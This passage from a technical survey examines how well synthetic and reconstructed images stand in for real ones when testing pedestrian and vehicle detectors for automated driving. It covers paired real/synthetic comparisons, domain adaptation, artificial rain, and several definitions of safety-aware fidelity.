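Hagn examined scene content by adding successive releases of VALERIE to the SynPeDS training comparison on Cityscapes. The score for people again rose with the number of human figures, and training on the full VALERIE dataset brought it within 1 percent of the score from training on Cityscapes itself. Across all classes, however, no synthetic dataset came close to the Cityscapes result of 82.3 percent.

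The number of frames mattered much less. VALERIE sequences with about 8,400 frames in total gave better results than the far larger SynPeDS dataset. One SynPeDS release lowered the score, which Hagn attributes to a bias in where its pedestrians stood. Rendering the same figures in new arrangements was therefore a poor way to improve the training data.

To compare street layouts, Hagn divided the images into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and mapped how often each cell contained a person. Hagn then used a two-dimensional version of the earth mover's distance to measure how much each map differed from the Cityscapes map. The VALERIE sequences with the most similar maps also gave the best results. But the fifth SynPeDS release, whose map was less similar than the fourth's, did better, probably because it contained more human figures.

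Because each release changed several things at once, the results do not show how many percentage points each factor contributed. Krump and Stütz kept the number of training images constant as they added car models and found no benefit beyond 80 models. The limit for human figures could be much higher, since a person's outline changes with movement and clothing. An experiment that varies only the number of figures could establish that limit.

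### Adapting the images or the detector

Domain adaptation tries to close the gap with machine learning instead of better rendering. One approach passes rendered images through a translation network such as CycleGAN. Such networks can add objects as well as remove pedestrians. Hagn reports that when they imitate Cityscapes, they often add the Mercedes star on the bonnet of the car that recorded the dataset. An engineer who tests with such images can no longer trace an error to its cause. The camera simulation avoids this problem because it applies known formulas and adds no objects.

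The other approach changes the detector, often using unlabelled real images. In a common version, a second network learns to predict from the detector's internal features whether an image is real or rendered. The detector is trained to make this prediction fail, so it comes to rely on features that both kinds of image share. This avoids labelling real images for training, but it can't repair a safety test. The adapted detector is a new system to test, and the team needs labelled real images to find out whether it has improved.

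Simple distortions of the training images can also improve results on real images. In *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, a dissertation from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Rüter (2026) evaluated more than 1,700 variations of models trained on synthetic images. Most of the work concerns aviation, such as finding the refuelling basket that a tanker aircraft trails behind it, but one of the three datasets consists of street scenes from KITTI. Rüter tested 25 kinds of alteration, including blur, noise and changes in contrast. Altering the colours was particularly effective, which fits the importance of colour in the drone experiments.

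The models also differed significantly in how well they transferred from synthetic to real images. Much depended on the backbone, the part of a network that extracts image features. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model as well as the simulator, and a value measured with an older model such as DeepLabV3+ may not hold for the detector in a new car.

### From better training to valid tests

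Whether the experiments support Hagn's confidence that the gap no longer significantly influences validation depends on which gap they measured.

Rüter distinguishes two meanings of the term. If S(a, b) is the score of a model trained on data a and tested on data b, they are:

G₁ = S(synthetic, synthetic) − S(synthetic, real)

G₂ = S(real, real) − S(synthetic, real)

G₁ shows how much a model trained on synthetic images loses when it moves to real ones. G₂ shows how much worse it is on real images than a model trained on them. The camera simulation reduced G₂ from 41.2 to 33.9 percentage points. Both quantities concern the value of synthetic images for training. For a safety test of a detector trained on real images, the relevant gap is a third one:

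G₃ = S(real, synthetic) − S(real, real)

If G₃ is positive, the synthetic test is too easy. Hagn and Grau's tuning experiments do not measure G₃, because Hagn and Grau never tested the Cityscapes-trained model on the rendered images, with or without artefacts. The SynPeDS comparison did test such a model on rendered images, but the scores on real images varied too much to serve as a standard.

There is still reason to expect better training images to make better tests. A model that trains on rendered people and then detects real ones must have learned features they share. A detector trained on real people may use the same features, and would then react to rendered people much as it does to real ones.

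Several results show why this expectation needs checking. Rüter's colour changes improved training without making the images more realistic, so there is no reason to think they would make a test more accurate. Random camera settings reduced the EMD almost as much as settings measured on the real images. In the drone experiments the gap was very large in one direction and small in the other, so the size of G₂ is a poor guide to G₃. For drone images this difference favoured testing, but a simulator could equally produce good training images and tests that are too easy.

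To check this directly, the team could run one fixed detector, trained on real images, on rendered scenes with and without the camera simulation, and on real images with similar content and the same labelling rules. If the simulated artefacts bring the rendered miss rate closer to the real one, and the detector misses the same kinds of people in both, the artefacts have improved the test. The team would need to run this check with the camera used on the car in question. Hagn's noise experiment showed that the same noise can help one model and harm another, so artefacts copied from one camera can distort a test of a detector built for another.

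## Testing the same scene in real and synthetic form

The most direct way to measure the reality gap in a safety test is to run one fixed model on real and synthetic images of the same scenes and check whether it fails in the same places. For this paired test, a team makes a synthetic counterpart of each real image. Krump and Stütz's drone photographs and rendered duplicates are pairs of this kind.

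As an invented example, let 200 pedestrians appear in both versions of a set of street scenes:

| | Found in the synthetic image | Missed in the synthetic image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found in the real image | 165 | 15 |
| Missed in the real image | 15 | 5 |

The detector misses 20 people in each version, a miss rate of 10 percent, so comparing the totals would show no gap. Yet the synthetic test exposes only 5 of the 20 real misses. The 15 people in the lower left, missed only in the real version, are cases of false confidence, and the 15 in the upper right, missed only in the synthetic version, are false alarms.

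A paired test requires a real recording of each scene, however good the rendering is, but teams use simulation largely for scenes that nobody has recorded or could safely record. The test shows how well results transfer in the recorded scenes, and the team needs a further argument to extend that finding to new ones.

### Virtual KITTI and its cloned streets

*Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early paired dataset for driving. The researchers used the game engine Unity to rebuild the scenes in five KITTI videos, which a car had recorded in Karlsruhe, mostly in sunshine. KITTI includes the measured positions of the camera and the surrounding cars, so software could put the virtual ones in the same places. The researchers added trees and buildings by hand and adjusted the sun until brightness and shadows resembled those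 in the video. Each virtual world took about one person-day to build.

To account for differences in labelling, they also set limits for each video on how much of a virtual car could be hidden or cut off by the image edge and still count. They chose these limits to match KITTI's human labels as closely as possible. They considered only cars, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about pedestrians.

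For *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) rendered the same scenes more realistically and repeated the comparison with a newer detector trained on real images. A tracker linked its detections from frame to frame. Tracking accuracy, which counts missed cars, false detections and confused identities as errors, averaged 91.5 percent on the real videos and 91.2 percent on the clones.

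The individual errors were less alike. The system missed 3.4 percent of the cars in the real videos and 7.1 percent in the clones, but fewer of its detections in the clones were false, so the two differences nearly cancelled out. The close match is also partly due to tuning, because in the original experiment the researchers chose the tracker's settings separately for each pair to maximise the summed accuracy on the real video and its clone. Cabon and colleagues likewise conclude only that settings with high and similar accuracy exist for every pair, whereas a safety test has to use the settings that the car will use.

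The cloned worlds also let the researchers change the weather and the time of day. The table shows the change in tracking accuracy compared with the unaltered clone, in percentage points:

| Condition | First Virtual KITTI | Virtual KITTI 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Morning | -6.4 | -0.9 |
| Sunset | -7.5 | -2.5 |
| Overcast | -4.5 | -0.3 |
| Rain | -29.8 | -16.5 |
| Fog | -72.8 | -79.6 |

Both versions contain the same cars on the same paths, yet the estimated effect of rain differs by almost half. Cabon and colleagues caution that the two versions are hard to compare because they produce these conditions in very different ways. The clones cannot show which estimate is closer to reality, because the real recordings show each drive in only one kind of weather. Fog is by far the worst condition in both versions, so the ranking is better supported than the size of the effects.

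More realistic rendering did not always bring results closer to those on real video. For one of the videos, Cabon and colleagues tested a network that estimates distances from a single camera. Its average relative error was 10.8 percent on the real video, 15.7 percent on the old clone and 22.6 percent on the new one. For another video, the results on both clones were within about 1.5 percentage points of the real result. A close match on one video is therefore weak evidence that another will match.

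### Regenerating Cityscapes from its labels

In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021), Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, including researchers from Fraunhofer IAIS and Volkswagen, wanted to know whether tests on synthetic data uncover the same failures as tests on real data. They generated the synthetic version of each scene from labels instead of rebuilding the scene in 3D.

The researchers tested HRNet, a network that assigns one of 19 classes to every pixel and was trained on real Cityscapes images. They took the label maps that human annotators had drawn for 500 other Cityscapes images and gave them to vid2vid, a generative network, also trained on Cityscapes, that turns sequences of label maps into video. Each generated image therefore has the same layout as the original photograph. They ran HRNet on both versions and calculated the mIoU for each image.

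Vid2vid works best with consecutive frames, but the 500 labelled images often jump in time. The researchers therefore made a second set of 15,000 images from the unlabelled frames in between, using labels from a more accurate segmentation network.

The linear correlation between the real and synthetic scores was 0.403 in the first set and 0.457 in the second. Correlations for individual classes were often higher, reaching about 0.7 for cars and people, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. They tended to be high for classes on which HRNet performed well, such as roads and buildings, but the correlation for sky was low despite good scores in both versions.

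A correlation of 0.7 for people means that when HRNet segments people badly in one version of an image, it tends to do so in the other. Engineers can therefore use bad synthetic scores to find real scenes worth checking. The correlation does not show that the scores are equally high, since it would be perfect even if every synthetic score were exactly 20 points below its real counterpart. Each score also covers all the people in an image, so it does not identify which of them HRNet missed.

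A network labels the larger set, and if it overlooks a pedestrian in a photograph, the label map omits that person and vid2vid does not draw them. HRNet is then not penalised for missing the real person, and the synthetic image has no corresponding person to detect. The set is therefore least informative about the people whom segmentation networks are most likely to miss.

### Similar scores from different mistakes

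Rosenzweig and colleagues also compared the mistakes HRNet made in the real and synthetic versions. For each true class, they calculated how much of its area HRNet assigned correctly and how much it assigned to each wrong class. It often labelled pavement as road or building, for instance. In the larger set, the mistakes were fairly similar in both versions for classes that cover large areas, such as road, pavement and sky. They differed for other classes, and the researchers conclude that errors do not always transfer and that synthetic data may suit tests of only some classes. Figures for small objects also fluctuate more, which is a disadvantage for a test of distant pedestrians.

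In a second, stricter analysis, the researchers described each segment in HRNet's output by 35 measurements, including its size, the shape of its boundary and the uncertainty of HRNet's predictions for its pixels. They trained a rule learner, a program that looks for simple conditions separating two groups, to decide from these measurements alone whether a segment came from a real or a synthetic image.

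The rule learner told real and synthetic images apart with rather high accuracy, and the best rules had a single condition. In the first set, most of these rules concerned segment boundaries, perhaps because vid2vid draws edges poorly. The two kinds of image were harder to tell apart in the larger set, whose images looked more realistic.

When the researchers kept only complete failures, segments that did not overlap the correct class at all, the rules became more accurate on average. So HRNet's failures on synthetic images were easier to recognise as synthetic than its output in general. How easily the rules could separate a class's real and synthetic segments had little to do with the difference between its real and synthetic IoU, so the IoU scores alone would not have revealed this.

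The synthetic images can still be useful. A detector can miss the same person in both versions with different uncertainty, and that difference may not matter for braking. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that practical testing may not require closing this gap completely. But the result rules out the simple argument that HRNet behaves identically on both kinds of image.

### Sending simulator labels through the same generator

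The pairs were the first stage of the method. In the second, Rosenzweig and colleagues generated images of scenes that are not in Cityscapes. They produced 100 random video scenes in CARLA, each about 140 frames long, and kept only the label maps. They then converted these maps to the Cityscapes classes and passed them through vid2vid.

They describe this as bypassing the gap. HRNet receives images from the same generator that produced the synthetic half of the pairs, rather than the images CARLA renders, which look quite unlike Cityscapes. The argument is that if HRNet's results transfer between real photographs and generated images in the pairs, they should also transfer for generated images of new scenes.

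This step relies on the researchers' explicit assumption that label maps from the simulator and from real streets differ less than the corresponding images do. There is good reason to expect this, because a label map leaves out noise, materials and lighting, which account for much of the difference in appearance. But the content of the maps can still differ, since the outlines of simulated people come from a limited set of 3D figures and the streets follow the simulator's own layouts. If vid2vid was never trained on the outline of a child jumping into the road, it may draw the child badly, and a miss would then reflect vid2vid's limits more than HRNet's.

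The average mIoU on the transformed CARLA scenes was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the regenerated Cityscapes images, and it varied between sequences. The types of error also differed most for these scenes. Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that some sequences contain content that is difficult for HRNet. Poorly generated images could also cause the drop, and one of their examples contains an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the CARLA scenes have no real counterparts.

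A team could test the assumption by staging some of the simulated scenes with actors or dummies on a closed road, filming them and comparing the results. The label maps also limit which claims the method can support. A map that marks a figure only as "person" does not specify clothing or lighting, so an engineer cannot use it to test how either affects the miss rate.

### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

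Developers now often make the synthetic half of a pair by reconstructing the recorded scene. Lindström and Hess, of the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, and their colleagues published a large comparison of this kind in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024). They tested three detectors on real images and on images from NeuRAD, then the leading reconstruction method for driving scenes. The test used 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, all recorded in daytime and without heavy rain. The researchers reconstructed each scene from most of its frames and kept the rest for the comparison, so every rendered image had a real counterpart that was not used in the reconstruction.

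Besides mean average precision, they calculated an agreement score, which would be 100 if the detections on the real and rendered images were identical. They treated the detections on the real images as ground truth and scored those on the rendered images against them, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores.

| Detector | Precision score on real images | Precision score on rendered images | Relative loss | Agreement |
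|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer perform almost equally on real images, but BEVFormer scores almost nine points higher on rendered images of the same moments. A team that compared them only in simulation would wrongly conclude that BEVFormer is clearly better. This is a serious problem for claims that a new version of a detector is an improvement, because the new version may score higher just by tolerating flaws in the reconstruction better.

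In this experiment the rendered test was too hard, whereas the drone-image test was generally too easy. Most of the loss came from missing or spurious detections, and the detectors located and sized the objects they did find fairly accurately. Agreement also fell with distance. The scores cover several object classes, with no separate figure for pedestrians, who are likely to be among the harder cases because NeuRAD treats every moving object as rigid, while a person's body changes shape when walking.

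Lindström and colleagues also tried to make the detectors less sensitive to rendering flaws by training them further on a mix of real and rendered images. FCOS3D's score on rendered images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, while its score on real images fell from 32.2 to 31.2. A team can use this method if the detector it puts in the car is the retrained one, which is a new system under test.

### Away from the recorded path

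Reconstructions are most reliable near the recorded path. The software adjusts its model of the scene until rendered views match the recordings, so the recordings constrain the model only where the camera looked and from the angles it had. For example, a parked van may hide the wall behind it from the recording camera. If the virtual camera moves two metres to the side, the wall comes into view and the software has to fill it in without any evidence.

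Many tests need such views. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025), which presents a simulator for complete driving systems, gives the example of checking whether a car steers around an obstacle instead of slowing down, which requires realistic images from positions to the side of the original drive.

Lindström and colleagues measured what happens there. They moved the virtual car sideways in a hand-checked selection of scenes, using detectors they had trained further on images with imitated rendering flaws. They then compared the results with the real detections, adjusted for the new position:

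| Position of the virtual car | FCOS3D agreement | PETR agreement | BEVFormer agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On the recorded path | 61.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| 1 metre to the side | 42.6 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| 2 metres to the side | 39.7 | 53.8 | 59.5 |

These figures are less conclusive than those for the recorded path, because no real camera was in the shifted position. Even in a real image from there, a detector might have found different objects, for example because a tree hid a pedestrian.

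A related experiment suggests that rendering is only part of the problem. The researchers rotated the virtual car and tested a model that maps lanes and road edges. At a 90-degree rotation, the model scored 5.2 on one split of the data. After training that included rotated views, it scored 17.3 on images from the same software. Much of the original drop therefore came from the model's lack of training on such views.

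A team could obtain real evidence for at least small viewpoint shifts by recording with two cameras a metre apart, reconstructing the scene from one camera's images and comparing the rendered views with the other camera's images.

Generative world models, which learn from recordings to produce new sensor data, can depart much further from what a camera recorded. When Waymo's simulator continues a real event with generated data, the simulated scene can be paired with the real one only up to the point where it leaves the recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue more generally that a learned simulator that matches recorded images may still be inaccurate once the car leaves the recorded path. They suggest checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors, using data that was not used to train the driving system or the simulator.

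### Newer comparisons and a vendor's figure

Recent work has extended the comparison from single images to whole drives. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scene with the same road and parked cars, then replaces CARLA's camera images with views rendered by Gaussian splatting. It compares the real drive with the simulation before and after this replacement. Because both versions of the simulation share one layout, a difference between them suggests an effect of appearance, while an error in both may come from the reconstructed layout or the vehicle model. The tested system is a network that steers directly from camera images at a fixed 20 km/h, so the design would need a detector and people in the scene to support a claim about pedestrians.

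Whole drives are also harder to pair than single images. If the network steers slightly differently in the simulation, the next camera image shows the road from a different position, and after a few seconds the two drives may no longer contain matching frames. A recorded image sequence avoids this problem but cannot show how the car's movements would have changed the camera images.

Parallel Domain, which sells a simulator based on digital copies of real places, claims in *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) that three standard detectors performed within 10 percent of their real-data results when detecting pedestrians in simulation. The gap, averaged over three detection scores, ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points across the detectors.

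The comparison used 245 real frames from residential streets in Waymo's public dataset and 30 synthetic frames from eight other places. The frames show different people, so nobody can check whether a detector misses the same person in both real and synthetic form. Parallel Domain acknowledged this mismatch and said it would do a pairwise comparison next. It also reported that the detectors tended to find a larger share of the people in its synthetic frames, possibly because small visual flaws caused them to draw more boxes. If detectors generally find more people in synthetic frames, the simulator would understate the real-world miss rate.

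Engineers who test such systems are more cautious. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, participants found perception particularly hard to test in simulation because light, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. They had discussed Gaussian splatting as a more realistic option, but still saw problems with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. The last problem affects pedestrians directly, as it did with NeuRAD. The study also warns that a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing perception.

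### Whether failures recur in physical tests

A physical test can show whether a simulated failure leads to a real one. In the robot experiment by Sohail and colleagues, nearly all the failures found in simulation recurred on the physical robot, but 28 patches of image noise that had looked harmless in simulation also drove it out of bounds. The researchers list sensor noise, friction, lighting and camera behaviour among the possible causes. They conclude that simulation is useful for finding failures, but that passing in simulation does not prove an input safe. The same pattern in a pedestrian test would support claims that the system has weaknesses, but undermine any claim based on the absence of failures.

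Evidence from full-size cars is thinner. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested a group of perception models mainly in simulation. It counts perception as robust if the models' average confidence in an object rises above 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance (25.55 metres on a dry road) and stays above that level. In a limited set of runs with a physical vehicle, perception got worse in line with the simulation. But the researchers also used those runs to calibrate the simulation, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with new data would be.

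Because physical tests are expensive, some researchers use other simulators instead. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in three simulators and treats a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all three. This probably removes many false alarms, since a strange reflection in one simulator is unlikely to appear in the others. But the remaining failures may not be real. If all three simulators draw perfectly sharp edges, a failure could occur in all of them but not with a real camera. The method also cannot detect false confidence.

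### Matching artificial rain to real rain

The same problem arises on test tracks, where engineers simulate rain by spraying water from nozzles. This rain may be unrealistic even though the sensors are real. Engineers usually describe it by its nominal intensity, but in earlier measurements at the German test site CARISSMA, a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced only about 31.

In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out which real rainfall such a spray represents. Over a year in Zhengzhou, China, they recorded the size and speed of drops in more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain. They then measured the facility's artificial rain, at its drizzle setting, at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. They scored the rain's realism at each point, with higher scores for drops more like those of natural rain of the same intensity.

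A sensor looks through a whole stretch of rain, so they calculated an equivalent intensity for each path through the area:

R = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the intensity at point i and wᵢ is the realism score there. If a path has one point with 10 mm/h and a realism of 0.6 and another with 20 mm/h and a realism of 0.2, its equivalent intensity is 12.5 mm/h, compared with a plain average of 15 mm/h.

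Each result comes with an uncertainty band, which grows if the intensity varies along the path or the drops are unrealistic. A final adjustment concerns the sensor. Xia and colleagues placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the number and strength of the returns with measurements in natural rain, made with the same type of lidar and dummy. If the returns fell outside the range seen in natural rain, they widened the band further. Four of the six paths show how the measures can conflict:

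| Path | Equivalent intensity in mm/h | Realism score |
|---|---:|---:|
| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

A single drizzle setting thus produced equivalent intensities from about 5 to 13 mm/h. Path II had the heaviest rain of the six paths but unrealistic drops. Path V had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received far more returns from the dummy there than in natural rain. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI as the best compromise, although the realism score on both is below 0.5 out of a maximum of 1.

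The study covers one setting at one facility and uses lidar returns instead of a detector's output, so its results cannot be used to predict how many pedestrians a camera system would miss in the rain. Its approach would still help with rendered weather. If the rain in each version of Virtual KITTI were matched to a real rainfall intensity, an engineer could tell whether the two estimates of its effect conflict or describe different amounts of rain.

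### What 235 studies leave out

The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, published in October 2026, found a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality in 132 of 235 studies, or 56 percent. Of all the studies, 76 percent try to reduce the reality gap and 94 percent report some form of validation or measurement. The 94 percent includes studies that only show a system performing better than before, without comparing it with reality.

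Perception is the main subject of 105 studies, 56 of which concern cameras alone. Only 12 studies deal with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and only 3 test a system made specifically to detect them, although some general object detectors in other studies also detect people. Reconstruction and generation are still a small part of this literature, with 6 studies using neural rendering to reduce the gap and 14 using diffusion models.

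The choice of measurements is a larger problem. The most common ones for perception are overall detection scores and image similarity measures. Neither shows whether a detector missed the same person in the real and synthetic versions of a scene, which is what a paired test is meant to show.

Lambertenghi and colleagues group the measurements into four families: sensor and perception software outputs, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use more than one family, and three use all four. Using several families does not by itself show how one affects another. A more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour, while a small delay in detecting a pedestrian can determine whether the car stops in time. To trace these effects, researchers would have to change one property of the simulated image and follow its effect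 through detection and braking to the test result.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public collections of paired simulated and physical tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail and separate routine scenes from those close to the limit. Of the surveyed studies, 80 percent release no code, data or other reusable material, so outsiders usually cannot count the disagreements scene by scene. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018 and excludes industrial reports. Companies may have run better paired tests internally, but a safety argument can rely on those tests only if an assessor is allowed to examine them.

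## Measuring fidelity by how the tested model responds

A paired test is impossible for a scene that exists only in the simulator, so a team needs another reason to treat the synthetic image as a substitute for a real one. Looking real to people is not a sufficient reason, because the details that make an image look real to them may not affect a detector.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) found that artificial fog that looked more realistic to people did not produce better detectors. In the study, 22 people compared pairs of foggy images, one made with the researchers' own software and one from an older dataset, and chose the new fog as more realistic in 93 percent of 440 judgements. The researchers then trained detectors on each kind of fog, trained them further on real foggy photographs and tested them on other real ones. Mean average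 precision was at most 27.2 percent with the new fog and 27.9 percent with the old, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Both kinds of fog used the same distance estimates in this second experiment, which removed some of the differences that people had seen. The experiment also concerns training rather than testing, but it is still a reason to be wary of judging test images by eye.

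Automatic measures of image similarity are poor predictors of a model's errors. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) compared several such measures with the errors of YOLOv3, an older detector, on KITTI and its virtual copy. Most correlations were weak, and some were in the wrong direction.

### Four definitions of fidelity

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define four kinds of fidelity, which differ in where they compare the real and synthetic versions. Each definition starts from a description of a scene, such as one pedestrian on a crossing in the rain. Let R be the set of all real images that match the description, x_s a synthetic image made from it, and f the model under test. The synthetic image is faithful if R contains at least one real image x that meets the condition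 in the table:

| Kind of fidelity | What it compares | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Input-value | Pixels | D_in(x_s, x) ≤ ε_in |
| Latent-feature | Activations inside the network | D_lf(f_l(x_s), f_l(x)) ≤ ε_lf for every chosen layer l |
| Output-value | The model's output | D_out(f(x_s), f(x)) ≤ ε_out |
| Safety-aware | The part of the output that matters for safety | S(f(x_s)) = S(f(x)) |

Each D is a distance, each ε is a tolerance the team sets, and f_l(x) stands for the activations in layer l. S keeps only the safety-relevant part of the output.

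Input-value fidelity does not involve the model, so it is the same for every detector. The other three depend on the model f, so an image can be faithful for one detector and unfaithful for another. Latent-feature fidelity suggests that the network processes both images similarly, but it does not guarantee the same output, because a small difference in the activations may be enough to change the result.

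All four definitions are weaker than they look because they use the words "at least one". Suppose ten real photographs match a description, and the detector finds the pedestrian in nine of them. A synthetic image is then faithful by the safety-aware definition whether the detector finds the pedestrian or misses it, since either result matches at least one of the photographs. A test could therefore consist entirely of faithful images and still give a miss rate far from the 10 percent measured on the real photographs.

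In practice, a team has only a few matching photographs from R, often just one. Another photograph in R may be closer to the synthetic image than any of these, so the measured distance is an upper bound on the distance to R. Cheng and colleagues consider this conservative.

### When close pixels guarantee close outputs

Cheng and colleagues prove a lemma that uses local robustness to connect input-value and output-value fidelity. A model is locally robust around an image if changing the image by less than a distance ε_r, called the robustness bound, cannot change the model's output by more than ε_out.

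If the synthetic image has input-value fidelity, some real image of the same scene lies within ε_in of it. If ε_in is within the robustness bound, robustness applies to that real image, so the model's outputs for the two images differ by no more than ε_out, which is the definition of output-value fidelity. If the nearest real image lies outside the bound, the outputs may still agree, but nothing guarantees it. Cheng and colleagues use this argument to explain the common objection that a photorealistic image is not a real one.

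Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) show in *LipSSD* that the bound can be extremely small for ordinary detectors. They trained a standard SSD detector on KITTI to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and it reached a mean average precision of 79.8 percent at an IoU of 0.5. They then used six methods to search for harmful changes to each image, with a total size of at most 1. Size was the square root of the sum of all squared changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to between 20.9 and 34.8 percent.

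Each image had 1024 by 1024 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A change of size 1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about a seventh of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which nobody could see. A rendered image that is off by 5 percent of the brightness range everywhere is at a distance of about 89 from the photograph, which would be far outside the bound of any image on which such an attack succeeded.

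These attacks search for the worst possible change, whereas a renderer's errors are not aimed at the detector, and most of them may be harmless. The result shows only that closeness in pixels does not prove that the outputs will match.

One could instead try to enlarge the bound. Lébé and colleagues built a version of SSD in which most layers cannot amplify a change to their input. On KITTI it scored 76.8 percent on unaltered images and between 65.3 and 76.4 percent under the same attacks. But the part of the network that positions the boxes has no such limit, and Lébé and colleagues describe guarantees for object detectors as still at an early stage. For now, the lemma is more useful for explaining why realism is not enough than for certifying a simulator.

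### A near car and a far car in the rain

Output-value fidelity can be too strict for a safety test. If a detector finds a pedestrian 200 metres away in the photograph but not in the rendering, the outputs differ, even though a car in slow traffic does not need to react yet. Safety-aware fidelity does not count such differences.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with an emergency braking system. The scene contains a near car, a far car and rain. The detector reports cars but not weather, so only the two cars can appear in its output, and only the near one matters for braking. Comparing two images means listing the cars the detector found in each, then removing every car except the near one from both lists.

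In their example, the detector misses both cars in the real image but only the far one in the synthetic image. The table adds two further cases:

| Found in the real image | Found in the synthetic image | Same output? | Safety-aware fidelity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither car | Near car only | No | No |
| Near car only | Both cars | No | Yes |
| Far car only | Neither car | No | Yes |

The first row is a case of false confidence, because the synthetic test does not reveal a dangerous miss. In the last row, the detector makes a serious mistake by missing the near car in both images, but the synthetic image is a good test because it reveals that mistake.

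How well the definition works depends on how well the relevant objects are chosen. A car 80 metres ahead matters far more on a motorway than at walking pace. Stopping distance, which Feifel and colleagues use for pedestrians, could set the cutoff, but it would have to change with speed and road surface. Cheng and colleagues also assume that two outputs with the same relevant objects lead the car to the same decision. That assumption could fail if the planner responds to a box's exact position or confidence score.

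### Counting disagreements on 90 street images

Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on 90 real images from KITTI and synthetic counterparts made in several ways. They made one set with style transfer, which repaints a picture in the manner of another, to give the photographs the look of CARLA. They made two others with ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a given structure. The structure was the edges in the photograph for one set and a map of distances for the other.

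All three sets start from the photograph, so most objects keep their position and shape. The experiment therefore leaves out much of the difference in content, and its counts could be too low for a real simulator.

The researchers ran three older detectors, FCOS, Faster R-CNN and SSD, on both versions. They counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in one version and missed in the other. For simplicity, they treated an object as relevant if it was large enough in the image. They then adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images. Each setting ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original in steps of 0.1, which gives 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, combinations. The table shows the number of inconsistencies with the best and the worst combination:

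| Detector | CARLA style | ControlNet with edges | ControlNet with distances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
| SSD | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

The choice of generator mattered far more than the tuning. For FCOS, switching from the CARLA style to ControlNet with edges roughly doubled the inconsistencies, and no adjustment of contrast or brightness came close to offsetting the increase. For SSD, the two generators were almost equal. A ranking of simulators made with one detector may therefore be wrong for another.

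The best settings also differed between detectors. On the CARLA-style images, FCOS did best with contrast and brightness raised to 1.2 and sharpness lowered to 0.8. SSD did best with contrast at 0.8 and brightness at 0.9, and worst with contrast, brightness and sharpness all at 1.2. For SSD, the best setting by the safety-aware count was not the best by output-value fidelity. A supplier that tunes a simulator for one customer's detector could make it worse for the next customer's.

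The gain from tuning is smaller than it appears from the ranges. Leaving the images unchanged is one of the 125 combinations, so for FCOS in the CARLA style, tuning removed at most 18 inconsistencies and probably fewer. Cheng and colleagues also chose the best settings on the same 90 pairs that they used for the final count. Even if the settings made no real difference, the best of the 125 combinations would look better than the rest by chance. The researchers acknowledge that practical use depends on the settings also working for new scenes, and they left testing on separate data to later work. They also omitted significance tests.

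They call object size an oversimplified substitute for a safety analysis. A child close to the car can cover fewer pixels than a lorry much farther away, so a size limit can exclude the child but keep the lorry.

The count also combines false confidence and false alarms, which have different consequences. An adjustment that removes 20 false alarms and adds 5 cases of false confidence would lower the total by 15 but make the simulator more dangerous to rely on. A team could give false confidence more weight when tuning the simulator.

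In a last experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT describe the photographs in words and DALL-E 3, an image generator, draw new images from the descriptions. They could not control the number or position of the vehicles precisely enough to match objects one by one, so they compared how often the detector missed nearby objects in each set of images, which again has the weakness of comparing totals.

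*Drive&Gen* (2025) later applied the same general idea to generated driving videos. It judges them by how differently a complete driving model plans its route in the real and generated versions of the same traffic.

### The same output for different reasons

Comparing outputs can miss differences in why a system produced them, a limitation that safety-aware fidelity shares. *Quantifying Fidelity* gives the example of a system that steers 20 degrees to the left in both versions of a scene. It reacts to a pedestrian in the real image, but in the synthetic image it reacts to a road sign next to a dog and misidentifies the dog. The outputs agree only by coincidence, so they could differ in the next scene.

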